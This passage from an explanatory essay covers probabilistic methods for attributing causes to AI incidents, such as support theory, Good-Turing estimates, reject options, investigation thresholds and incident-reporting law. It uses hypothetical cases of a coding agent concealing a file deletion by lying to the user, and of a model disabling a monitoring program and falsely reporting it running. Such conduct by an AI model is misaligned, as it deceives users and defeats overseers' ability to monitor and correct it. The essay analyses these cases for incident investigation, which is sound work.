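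The experiment shows that the groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was more accurate, because it didn't compare their answers with records of why cars fail to start. Some unlisted causes of AI incidents are also ones nobody has thought of, and the experiment didn't test how people allow for those, because the causes it removed were familiar. Still, someone who overlooks ignition trouble because it isn't listed seems unlikely to give enough probability to a failure they have never imagined.

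### Support theory

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered an explanation that covers both results. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

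P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

According to the theory, a broad description such as "some other cause" usually has less support than the same possibilities listed by name, and never more. Naming them can remind people of some they had overlooked or make familiar ones more prominent. Judging each possibility separately and adding up the support can raise the total further.

Suppose a classifier of the missing-files report assigns a support of 4 to ordinary error and 2 each to concealment, wrong permissions and hostile text. When all four causes are listed, the probability of concealment is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. If someone asks only whether the agent concealed the deletion, the other three causes merge into a single answer, "no". If merging them halves their combined support from 8 to 4, the probability of concealment rises to 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. Asking about each cause this way would give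 four probabilities that add up to 157%.

"Other" may lose the most probability when the named cause looks most convincing. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes an earlier experiment about a murder with five suspects. People judged each suspect's probability of guilt, and the total came to more than 100%. The excess was larger when the story contained stronger evidence against every suspect. One explanation is that people who have a strong suspect in mind don't consider each alternative separately. An incident report with a damning screenshot could have the same effect on a classifier.

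#### The physicians' study

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read a short case about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%.

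Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave the same possibilities 69%, counting the three extra diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above". The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. Most doctors presumably know that appendicitis causes this kind of pain, so they did not need new medical knowledge to give it more weight.

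The researchers then asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%. When 149 medical students in Toronto estimated either the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay or his chance of dying during it, the two averages added up to 99%, so the physicians' excess did not come from a general tendency to exaggerate whatever the question mentioned. With only two outcomes, neither question grouped several possibilities under one broad description.

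The wording also affected which tests medical students recommended. Among 148 students who read about a woman with a fever and a headache, 32% recommended a brain scan when the case mentioned five possible diagnoses, but only 20% did when it mentioned sinusitis alone. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible. In incident work, classifiers could similarly be less likely to ask for logs if the form lists only "user error" and "other".

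Auditors show the effect too. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff at large accounting firms judged a possibility more than twice as likely when they assessed it in four parts instead of as a whole.

### Disputes about the explanation

People may give "other" too little probability for reasons that have little to do with forgetting. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations. The first, availability, is that the missing causes don't come to mind. The second, ambiguity, is that people are unsure where one branch ends, so they might count a missing ignition fault under "other engine problems". The third, credibility, is that people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes.

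These explanations need different remedies. Reminders would help with availability, and clearer definitions would help with ambiguity. For credibility, the classifier needs to know how the list was made. Trusting the list is sometimes reasonable, since an engineer who has investigated hundreds of deletions probably included the common causes. But Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this kind of inference fully explains their results, because the Tel Aviv physicians knew that others were judging different outcomes.

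Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people start by dividing probability equally among the categories they are shown, then adjust too little. This would explain why "other" grew at all in the car experiment, since an equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four. Adding categories therefore doesn't reliably correct the probability given to "other". People shown a list of fifteen obscure causes and one common one could give far too much probability to the obscure ones.

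Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, found that naming an example can even lower the probability people give a category. In one question, 162 students in Britain and the United States read about Sarah, an eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets", others "horses or some other types of pets", and a third group saw tarantulas instead of horses. Logically, the example makes no difference, because the rest of the category is still included.

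The average answer across the questions was 56.2 out of 100 with no example, 57.3 with a likely example such as tarantulas, and 44.6 with an unlikely one such as horses. Students who had only memorised a list containing the unlikely example gave an average of 55.0, so having it in mind was not enough to lower the answer. The drop to 44.6 contradicts support theory's claim that naming parts of a category never reduces its support, although the test had only seven usable questions. By analogy, a classifier might give less probability to unlisted causes when asked about "a cosmic ray that altered the computer's memory, or some other cause" than when asked about "some other cause" alone.

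*Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments* challenges another part of the theory, the formula's assumption that the support for one possibility doesn't depend on the alternatives. When people judged a cyclist's chances in a simulated race, their answers systematically violated this assumption. A correction worked out for one list of causes may therefore be wrong for another.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend dividing broad categories into parts and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, which is sensible for causes that someone can name. The evidence also favours asking about frequencies rather than probabilities, since Tversky and Koehler report that the effect is weaker for frequencies. But Fischhoff and colleagues asked about frequencies, using 100 delayed trips, and their students still largely overlooked the missing branches. None of these remedies can divide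 up the part of "other" that nobody has thought of, so its size has to be estimated from past cases.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen kind

The calculation is simple if the list of causes was written before anyone looked at the cases. Suppose engineers investigate 200 cases of missing files using the original list of four causes and find that 8 had some other cause. That gives "something else" a probability of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8%. Because the likelihood of the agent's false reply under "something else" is unknown, the posterior probability of "something else" after that reply could be as high as 30% with a prior of 4%, or 47% with a prior of 8%.

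Usually, though, people add causes to the list as they find them. If the engineers do this for every cause, none of the 200 cases is still labelled "other", and the observed share is zero. The next case could still have a new cause.

Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked on this kind of problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published the solution in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is:

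chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

Suppose the 200 incidents include 14 kinds that have each occurred once. The estimate is 14 ÷ 200, or 7%.

We can see why this works by removing one of the 200 cases at random. Its kind will be absent from the other 199 only if it is one of the 14 that occurred once, which has a 7% chance. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally probable, the last case to arrive is like one removed at random, so it had a 7% chance of being of a new kind. The chance for the 201st case should be nearly the same.

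The algebra confirms this. Let kind k have probability p(k). After n cases, the chance that the next one is new is the sum over all kinds of:

p(k) × [1 − p(k)]ⁿ

The expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in n + 1 cases is the same sum multiplied by n + 1. Dividing the number of such kinds by n + 1 therefore gives, on average, the chance that case n + 1 is of a new kind. When n is large, dividing the number of kinds seen once in the first n cases by n is a close approximation. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or what the unseen ones are like.

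The estimate is less precise than it looks. If another 6 kinds have occurred twice, statistician Warren Esty's 1983 formula gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 12%. The estimate can also be absurd in very small collections. The chance that the next incident has a new cause would be 100% after ten incidents with ten different causes, and zero after ten incidents with two causes seen five times each.

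The estimate also needs adjusting if the list leaves out kinds that have occurred only once. Many developers would wait for a second case before naming a cause. Their records would then show 14 of the 200 cases, or 7%, under "other", but the chance that the next case will belong there is about 13%. To see why, suppose one case is removed at random and the list is rebuilt from the remaining 199. The removed case's kind would be missing from the new list if it had been seen only once, as in 14 cases, or only twice, as in another 12. Those 26 cases are 13% of the 200.

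### The Dirichlet-process rule

A different rule comes from the Dirichlet process, a probability model for cases that fall into an unlimited number of kinds:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind = c ÷ (n + c)

Here n is the number of cases so far and c is a constant that expresses how varied the kinds are expected to be. The chance that the next case is of a kind that has already occurred m times is m ÷ (n + c). With 200 cases and c = 15, the chance of an unseen kind is 15 ÷ 215, or 7%. After 400 cases it falls to 3.6%.

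Sandy Zabell explained the reasoning behind rules of this kind in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992). Classical theories of induction start from a fixed list of possible outcomes, so they do not cover outcomes nobody has thought of. In 1838, Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule that left room for new kinds of outcome, but he did not justify it. Zabell justified it using work by the mathematician John Kingman.

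The solution is to assign probabilities to how cases group together, without naming the groups. An investigator who has not yet thought of "interference between copies" cannot give it a prior probability, but can give one to the first and third cases being alike and the second being different. If the probability of any such grouping depends only on the sizes of its groups, and not on the order in which the cases arrived, the cases are exchangeable in the sense the theory needs. The Dirichlet-process rule follows if we also assume that the chance of the next case being of a known kind depends only on how often that kind has occurred and the total number of cases, and that the chance of it being a new kind depends only on the total.

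The second assumption is questionable for incidents. With a fixed constant, someone who has found 100 kinds in 200 cases must give the same chance of a new kind as someone who has found three. Analysts can partly avoid this by estimating the constant from the number of kinds found, but the two methods may still disagree. If the 200 incidents contain 40 kinds, the best-fitting constant is about 15, and both methods give about 7%. If they contain only 20 kinds, 14 of them seen once, the Good-Turing estimate is still 7%, but the fitted Dirichlet-process rule gives about 2.6%. A few very common causes and many rare ones could easily produce such a record, and in that case the Good-Turing estimate is safer. A later version of the rule adds a second constant, which lets the chance of a new kind increase with the number already seen.

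If the 201st incident is of a new kind, the Good-Turing estimate rises to 15 ÷ 201, or 7.5%, whereas the estimate from the Dirichlet-process rule with a constant of 15 falls slightly. The rise in the Good-Turing estimate is consistent with Ruhmkorff's point that a discovery can be a reason to make the catch-all larger.

The Dirichlet process is more useful for small collections and for planning. A developer with ten incidents can take the constant from an earlier product to avoid an estimate of zero or 100%. With a constant of 15, the model also predicts about ten new kinds over the next 200 incidents, which helps decide how many engineers to keep available. The model assumes that new kinds never run out, which is more plausible for software that changes every month than for a simple machine.

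### New models and new uses

Both methods assume that the next case could have arrived at any earlier point, which is no longer true when a new model is introduced. Suppose that 150 of the 200 incidents involved an old version of the coding agent and 50 a new one, and that 10 of the 14 kinds seen once came from the new version. Pooling the two versions puts the chance that the next incident is of an unseen kind at 14 ÷ 200, or 7%, but the chance is about 4 ÷ 150, or 3%, for the old version and 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, for the new one.

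A new use can have the same effect even if the model doesn't change. If customers start running several copies of the agent on one project, years of incidents with single agents are little help in estimating how many new kinds of failure to expect.

On the day of a release, there are no incidents from the new version. The developer could count how many of the first 50 incidents after each earlier release were of kinds not seen before. If the shares ranged from 5% to 20%, that range would be a better starting point than an estimate from the old version's mature record. Using that range still assumes that the new release is like the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it gives the agent new powers, such as access to a customer's email.

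Exchangeability can also fail within a single version. An attacker who finds a weakness may use it fifty times in a week, and those fifty incidents carry less information about the variety of failures than fifty unrelated ones. Repeated reports of the same event are a simpler problem. If 7 of the 14 unusual incidents each had a second report counted as a separate incident, only 7 kinds would appear to have occurred once, and the estimate would fall to 7 ÷ 207, or 3.4%. Public databases can also make the estimate too high, because they favour unfamiliar failures.

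Undetermined cases should not count as a separate kind of failure. If 6 of the 14 had too little evidence to classify, removing them from both counts would give 8 ÷ 194, or 4.1%. But some of those 6 may have had new causes that the surviving evidence could not reveal, so 4.1% could be too low.

### How finely to divide the kinds

Even with exchangeable cases and perfect records, the probability to give to "other" depends on which incidents count as the same kind. The table shows three ways of sorting the same 200 hypothetical incidents. The constant for the Dirichlet-process rule is fitted to the number of kinds in each row.

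| Sorting | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Good-Turing | Dirichlet process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 12 | 2 | 1% | 1.3% |
| Medium | 40 | 14 | 7% | 7% |
| Fine | 90 | 60 | 30% | 24% |

The Good-Turing estimate depends on how finely the classification scheme divides incidents. It is 100% if every difference in detail puts an incident in its own category, and zero if all incidents fall under "the agent made a mistake" or "it did not". A figure of 7% therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scheme that produced it.

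One workable rule is to treat two incidents as the same kind if the same repair would have prevented both. The estimate is then the chance that the next incident will need a repair nobody has yet identified, which a developer can plan for. For the catch-all in a Bayesian calculation, the kinds have to be as broad as the causes on the list. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misreads an accented letter may need a new repair, but this is still an ordinary error and does not belong under "something else".

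## Labelling, deferring and investigating

For the missing files, the earlier calculation gave ordinary error a probability of 72% and concealment 8%. The company that makes the agent now has to decide what to enter as the cause and whether to investigate further. A wrong entry would mislead anyone who later counts the causes, while failing to investigate could leave a deceptive agent running on other people's computers. A case can therefore be too uncertain to label but still worth investigating, even for a cause that is probably not the true one.

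### When to withhold a label

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for withholding a label in 1970. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it for any number of categories. If a wrong label costs 1 and withholding the label costs c, the rule is:

withhold the label if the highest posterior probability ≤ 1 − c

Otherwise, the most probable label is the best choice. A label with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is also 1 − p. Withholding a label has a lower expected loss whenever 1 − p exceeds c.

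Suppose withholding a label carries a loss of 0.2, because someone will have to come back to the case. The threshold for entering a label is then 80%, and ordinary error is only 72% likely. Entering it would carry an expected loss of 0.28, against 0.2 for withholding, so the right entry is "undetermined".

Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't require an exact probability. With the same penalty of 0.2 for withholding a label, any probability above 80% leads to the same decision, whether it is 88% or 96%. For the missing files, the range found earlier for ordinary error, 53% to 75%, is entirely below 80%, so the label is withheld wherever the probability falls in that range. If the penalty were 0.3, the threshold would be 70%, and the decision to label would depend on the placeholder for unlisted causes.

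The loss assigned to withholding a label has to include everything that follows from it. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) counts both human review and the reviewer's own error rate. If an expert's time adds a loss of 0.1 and the expert still mislabels one case in ten, the total loss from deferring is 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2. If the expert is wrong three times in ten, the total is 0.4, the threshold drops to 60%, and entering "ordinary error" straight away has a lower expected loss. An expert who has only the same screenshot will probably be wrong about that often, so there is little point in referring the case without a way to get more evidence.

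A classifier can also record a shortlist of likely labels. The same paper cites work by Straitouri and colleagues in which human experts working with AI did better when they saw a small set of candidate labels. For the missing files, a shortlist of ordinary error, wrong permissions and concealment has a combined probability of 91%, and is more useful to an investigator than an empty field.

#### Unequal costs and uncertain probabilities

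In this form, Chow's rule treats every wrong label as equally harmful. But wrongly entering "deliberate concealment" accuses a product of deceiving its users, which might do ten times as much harm as another wrong entry. If a wrong label does w times as much harm as others, the threshold for using it becomes 1 − c ÷ w, which is 98% here. Even after the recovered log raised the odds of concealment against ordinary error to 160 to 70, the probability of concealment would be at most 70%, well below that threshold.

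*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact posterior probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It proposes limiting the share of cases a classifier may leave unlabelled, which avoids having to state how bad each kind of error is. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings by Fumera and colleagues that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors. They addressed this by using separate thresholds for different categories. For incident reports, a high threshold for accusations and a lower one for routine causes would be sensible.

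A higher threshold means fewer wrong labels but more unlabelled cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a common way to plot this trade-off, with the error rate against the share of unlabelled cases. A developer could draw that curve from a few hundred cases that engineers have already solved.

Withholding labels also distorts later base rates. In the 1,000 hypothetical cases of missing files, the agent falsely says the files are intact in 97, including 8 of the 10 concealments. If the false reply is the only evidence, all 97 are labelled "undetermined", and anyone who counts labels will find at most 2 concealments. Adding up the probabilities gives a better estimate, because 97 cases with an 8.2% chance of concealment each come to about 8. The probabilities are therefore worth storing even when no cause is recorded.

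#### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Chow's rule compares only the causes it is given. Suppose, as before, that the user's files appear in a stranger's project, which is equally improbable under all four named causes. A classifier that considers only those four will still put the probability of ordinary error at about 73%, its share of their combined base rates. With a threshold of 70%, it would label the report "ordinary error", and nobody would notice that the report was unusual.

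*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a program to withhold a prediction. In ambiguity rejection, the program cannot reliably tell the known categories apart. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike the program's training data. More training data may not resolve ambiguity, because the facts that would separate the categories may be missing from every case. For example, more screenshots would still not show why the delete command ran.

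A check for novelty can run as a separate filter before any classification. Hendrickx and colleagues list transparency among the advantages of this arrangement, because it is clear why a case received no prediction. In incident work, the filter could flag cases whose evidence is very improbable under every named cause. A person needs to read these cases, which may have an unlisted cause but may also be corrupted logs or jokes. An ambiguous case is instead labelled "undetermined" and needs better evidence.

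### When to investigate

Whether to investigate depends on what the developer could lose by not investigating. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to an investigation and a loss of 50 to missing a real concealment, in units separate from those used for labels. If an investigation would always uncover concealment, its expected benefit is 0.08 × 50, or about 4, which is well above 1. The developer should therefore investigate, even though the agent probably made an ordinary mistake.

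The break-even probability is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. With the likelihoods used earlier, the posterior exceeds 2% if concealment causes more than about 1 in 440 cases of missing files. So a developer unsure whether the base rate is 0.5% or 5% should investigate. If investigations uncover only half of concealments, the expected benefit falls to about 2 and the break-even probability rises to 4%, but the decision stays the same.

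Doctors have used this kind of calculation since Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced it in the 1970s. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review how it applies to tuberculosis, which doctors often have to treat without a firm diagnosis. The probability above which treatment is worthwhile is:

threshold = harm of treating a healthy person ÷ (that harm + benefit of treating a sick person)

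When a test is available, two thresholds replace that single one. The test is pointless below the lower threshold, and above the upper one the doctor should treat without waiting for the test. Between them, the doctor should test and follow the result.

The developer's drastic option is to suspend the agent for every customer. Suppose that this costs 20 if the agent was not concealing anything and saves 50 if it was. Without any way to investigate, suspension is worthwhile above 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. Now add an investigation that costs 1, detects 90% of concealments and wrongly finds concealment in 5% of other cases. The best choice then depends on the posterior probability of concealment:

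| Probability of concealment | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 4% | Leave the agent running and do not investigate |
| About 4% to 75% | Investigate, and suspend the agent only if the investigation finds concealment |
| Above about 75% | Suspend the agent at once |

At 8%, the missing files call for an investigation and nothing more drastic.

People may intuitively set these thresholds too high. de Rooij and colleagues found that calculated thresholds for treating tuberculosis were around 2% to 3%, whereas most physicians said they would not treat a patient whose probability of having the disease was below 20% to 50%. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the intuitive threshold was 52.5%. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8%, or 11.9% when the calculation included cost and regret. Clinicians may set higher thresholds because they consider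 a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than one caused by withholding treatment.

An incident team could easily make the same mistake by waiting until concealment looks likely before checking for it. The case for a low threshold for checking is stronger here than in medicine, because reading an agent's logs does much less harm than an unnecessary course of drugs. Treatment is closer to suspending the agent.

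#### Preserving evidence and setting priorities

Investigators can lose the chance to read a session's logs if the company deletes them after, say, 30 days. Saving the logs costs far less than having an engineer read them. If saving them costs 0.05, and losing them would mean missing the concealment, saving is worthwhile whenever the probability of concealment is above 0.1%. A developer should therefore save the logs for almost every report of missing files and decide later which ones to read.

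A team with more reports than engineers also needs to decide which cases to investigate first. It can reasonably rank them by the probability of the serious cause times the cost of missing it, divided by the cost of investigating. A report with a 1% chance of concealment in a hospital's records system, where a miss might cost 5,000, should come before the report about the user's project folder, which has an 8% chance. The team should still investigate a few cases at random to estimate base rates.

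### Keeping uncertainty in the record

A database needs a way to record a probable cause without presenting it as established. In Pittaras and McGregor's Goals, Methods and Failures scheme, annotators label each cause "known" if they are nearly certain and "potential" if they have above-average certainty. They also link the label to passages in the reports and explain their reasoning. In early work on about 12% of the AI Incident Database, expert annotators used the two labels about equally often.

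The written reasons let a later reader check the label. Paeth and colleagues describe a process in which experts and editors can upgrade or downgrade the marker as they review a case. If the developer publishes a log showing a mistyped path, an editor can change "ordinary error" from "potential" to "known" and see what the original judgment was based on.

Two words make a coarse scale, though. Ordinary error, at 72%, would count as "potential", but concealment, at 8%, probably would not, and omitting it would hide the possibility that justifies an investigation. A fuller entry for the missing files might read: "Undetermined. Ordinary error 53–75%, concealment below 9%, four named causes considered. Server log requested, review in two weeks."

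Another weakness is that the scheme's annotators consult the labels of similar past incidents. For example, after Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him, annotators looked up two earlier translation failures to help infer the technical cause. This is a reasonable use of base rates, but the earlier labels may be guesses. If annotators keep choosing a cause because others chose it before, it will seem increasingly common without any new evidence. Counting only "known" causes avoids this, but favours causes that are easy to prove.

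#### Requiring a quotation

*Whose Risks Count?* applied a stricter rule to 9,001 incidents, of which 1,901 form its main analysis. Two language models coded the incidents from their records and the articles cited in them. The models had to support each label by quoting exactly the shortest passage that states it, and a label was void if the quoted passage didn't appear in the source. If nothing supported a value, they had to enter "unknown" and could not fill the gap from general knowledge. They could use "other" only for harms that fit no listed type, and there was a separate code for cases with no harm to any living being.

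Requiring a quotation prevents a coder from inventing a cause, but a quotation proves only that someone made a claim. If the user writes "it lied to cover its tracks", a coder could quote those exact words to support a label of concealment. The instructions also count a harm as reported when someone only alleges it in a lawsuit or complaint. It would help to record who made each claim and whether they could have known it was true. The user knows that the files are gone, but cannot know why the agent said otherwise.

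The codebook is also less cautious about the type of risk than about other fields. Coders must choose one of 24 types, and the instructions give "an agent deleting files" as an example of a lack of capability or robustness. That default is usually right if ordinary error is the most common cause. But the list has other types for attacks on AI systems, AI that pursues its own goals, and harm from several agents interacting. Deletions with those causes could be coded as lack of capability because no article gave the cause. A count of that type would then include both proven errors and unexplained deletions.

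### Agreement between coders

Researchers often defend their labels by showing that two coders agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 failures of AI systems into six classes and asked an engineer to label 20 of them independently. The engineer received the class definitions and the incident descriptions, but no examples. The two agreed on all 20 (kappa = 1.00), whereas chance alone would have produced about 21% agreement.

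The engineer nevertheless flagged four of the 20 cases as ambiguous. Two involved invented legal advice or citations, which could belong under model behaviour because of how the failure arose or under safety and compliance because of its legal consequences. Both coders chose safety and compliance, so anyone who used the labels to study causes would be misled in both cases. The coders' perfect agreement therefore isn't evidence that the labels identify what went wrong. Bajaj regards it as strong evidence that the classes are clear enough for experts to apply consistently, which is plausible, although with only 20 cases the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 83%.

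The missing files give a more extreme example, in which two coders agree perfectly because they share a mistaken rule. Suppose both read the 1,000 hypothetical cases and enter "concealment" whenever the agent falsely says that the files are intact and "ordinary error" otherwise. Their kappa would be 1.00, but only 8 of their 97 concealment labels would be correct.

The same caution applies when the coders are language models. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed on the type of risk with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90, but two models from one company may well make the same mistakes. The comparison with a human coder on 100 incidents is better evidence. Kappa was 0.92 across the labels, though the human also had to work from public records. Measuring accuracy requires cases whose causes investigators have established from logs or experiments.

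Disagreement between coders can be useful. Pittaras and McGregor take it as a sign that an incident is opaque or hard to diagnose. If one coder enters "ordinary error" and another "wrong permissions", forcing them to agree would discard that information. The database could keep both labels, and the case could be investigated if the difference matters.

### How other fields handle unexplained cases

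Several older reporting systems have had to separate cases that investigators cannot explain from cases that nobody documented well enough.

| Field | Well documented, but no category fits | Too little information |
|---|---|---|
| Drug safety | No separate grade | "Conditional" or "unassessable" |
| Aviation | "Other" | "Unknown or undetermined" |
| Software vulnerabilities | "Other" | "Insufficient information" |
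| Causes of death | Depends on the classification | Ill-defined cause |
| Unidentified aerial phenomena | Selected for further analysis | Archived for lack of data |

#### Drug side effects

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs its drug-monitoring database, publish six categories for judging whether a drug caused a patient's symptoms. Four range from "certain" to "unlikely". "Conditional" means that the assessor needs more data or is still examining it, and "unassessable" means that the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can supplement it. The scale has no "other" category because the assessor judges one suspected drug at a time instead of choosing from a list of causes.

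An assessor regrades a conditional case when the missing data arrive. An unassessable report gets no further individual assessment, but it can stay in the database, where statistical methods may still detect a pattern across many reports. The missing-files case would be conditional on the day of the user's post, because the developer may have logs. It would be unassessable if the user had wiped the computer and the developer's logs had expired. If an AI database used both labels, its staff could request evidence only for cases where it may still exist.

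#### Aviation accidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team maintain a common list of accident and incident categories. The list has an "other" code for events that no category covers and an "unknown or undetermined" code for events with too little information to classify, including missing aircraft. The categories describe what happened, such as a runway excursion, and investigators determine why, but separating "other" from "unknown" would work equally well for causes.

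The "unknown" code also covers events about which investigators expect to learn more, so it combines cases that drug assessors would keep apart. Investigators can recode an event as they learn more. Under ICAO's rules, a state must reopen a closed investigation if significant new evidence appears. Malaysia's investigators reported in 2018 that they could not determine why flight MH370 had disappeared four years earlier, and finding wreckage or a flight recorder would be a reason to resume the investigation. An "undetermined" AI incident should likewise stay open to new evidence, however old the incident is.

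#### Software vulnerabilities

Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assign each software flaw a type of weakness. They use "insufficient information" if the details are unknown and "other" if the type is not in the part of the standard list that the database has adopted. An "other" flaw may therefore be familiar and have a name on the full list. A rise in "other" could mean that the shorter list is out of date. Someone looking for new kinds of AI failure should rule out that explanation first.

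Analysts can revise an entry when someone supplies new information, but they cannot keep every entry up to date. In April 2025, NIST gave entries published before 2018 the status "deferred", meaning it no longer planned to prioritize updating them. Users who see that status can at least tell that an entry is incomplete because of a shortage of staff, not because of a judgment about the flaw.

#### Ill-defined causes of death

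Death certificates sometimes give only a symptom, such as heart failure or old age, or no usable cause. For its global estimates, the WHO shares out deaths with ill-defined causes among communicable and non-communicable diseases in proportion to the deaths already assigned to them. It shares out injuries of undetermined intent separately, among the types of injury. This changes only the totals. The individual certificates stay as they were, and usually nobody investigates those deaths further.

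An incident database could do the same. Suppose 150 of 200 cases of missing files have an established cause, and concealment accounts for 3 of them. Dividing the other 50 among the known causes in the same proportions adds 1 concealment, for a total of 4. This assumes that the undetermined cases have the same mix of causes as the rest, which is doubtful for a cause that destroys evidence. If agents that conceal a deletion also tend to erase their logs, the 50 might include 4 concealments, and the true total would be 7. Proportional sharing also assigns no cases to a cause that nobody has listed. It is suitable for rough totals, but a database should keep the original "undetermined" labels alongside them.

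#### Unidentified aerial phenomena

The US Department of Defense's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office examines reports of unexplained objects, mostly in the air. Its annual report of November 2024 covered 757 reports received between May 2023 and June 2024. The office attributed 292 to ordinary things such as balloons, birds and drones. It archived 444 because they lacked enough data to analyse, and staff can return to them if more information appears. It passed 21 to intelligence and scientific partners for further analysis.

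Combining the last two groups would make 61% of the reports "unexplained", but only 21 reports, or 3%, had enough data to analyse and still seemed to need a special explanation. Those 21 are not evidence of anything extraordinary, since further analysis may resolve them. Similarly, if a company announced hundreds of unexplained agent failures without saying how many had usable logs, readers could not tell how many remained puzzling after analysis.

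### Legal deadlines before the cause is known

Some laws require a company to report an incident before it could reasonably finish investigating. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

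These deadlines depend mainly on the harm, which is usually visible early. The provider must also have established a link between the AI system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, but it doesn't need to know why the system failed. It can send an incomplete first report and complete it later. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer that immediately patched the agent and overwrote the faulty version could break that rule.

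Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so its date appears unchanged. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed provisions include the rules that define those systems. Its reporting duty therefore seems unlikely to bind anyone before December 2027. The separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025.

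California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of event that qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
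- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

The clause on deception requires no harm, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and behaviour in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. The missing-files incident would not qualify even if the agent had lied, because it would have deceived a user about a project folder without undermining its developer's monitoring.

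This clause is unusual because the duty to report depends on the cause. Suppose a developer finds that one of its most capable models switched off a monitoring program during ordinary work and then reported that the program was running. If the model did this to escape monitoring, and the catastrophic risk is high enough, the developer must report it. If the model had confused two similar commands, there was no deception and the clause doesn't apply. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and it is unclear whether a developer that thinks there is a 30% chance of deception has discovered an incident.

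A developer could exploit this by never investigating far enough to be sure. An unnecessary report does much less harm than failing to report a model that evades its developer's controls. The safer course is therefore to save the evidence, start investigating at once and, if the cause is still uncertain as the deadline approaches, report the event as suspected deception and list the other possible causes.

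## Incidents with more than one cause

An incident can have more than one cause, which is easy to overlook when working from a list of possible causes. The calculations for the missing files assumed exactly one cause, since the probabilities had to add up to 100%. But the agent may have mistyped a path in a delete command while also having permission to delete folders it had no reason to touch. Either the right path or tighter permissions would have saved the files, so "ordinary error" and "wrong permissions" would both be correct labels.

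Bayes' rule still works if each combination of causes is treated as a separate hypothesis, because exactly one combination is true. Four named causes give 16 combinations, including the one in which none is present. Few developers have enough solved cases to estimate 16 base rates and likelihoods, so it is more practical to study two or three causes that could plausibly have acted together.

### When one cause excuses another

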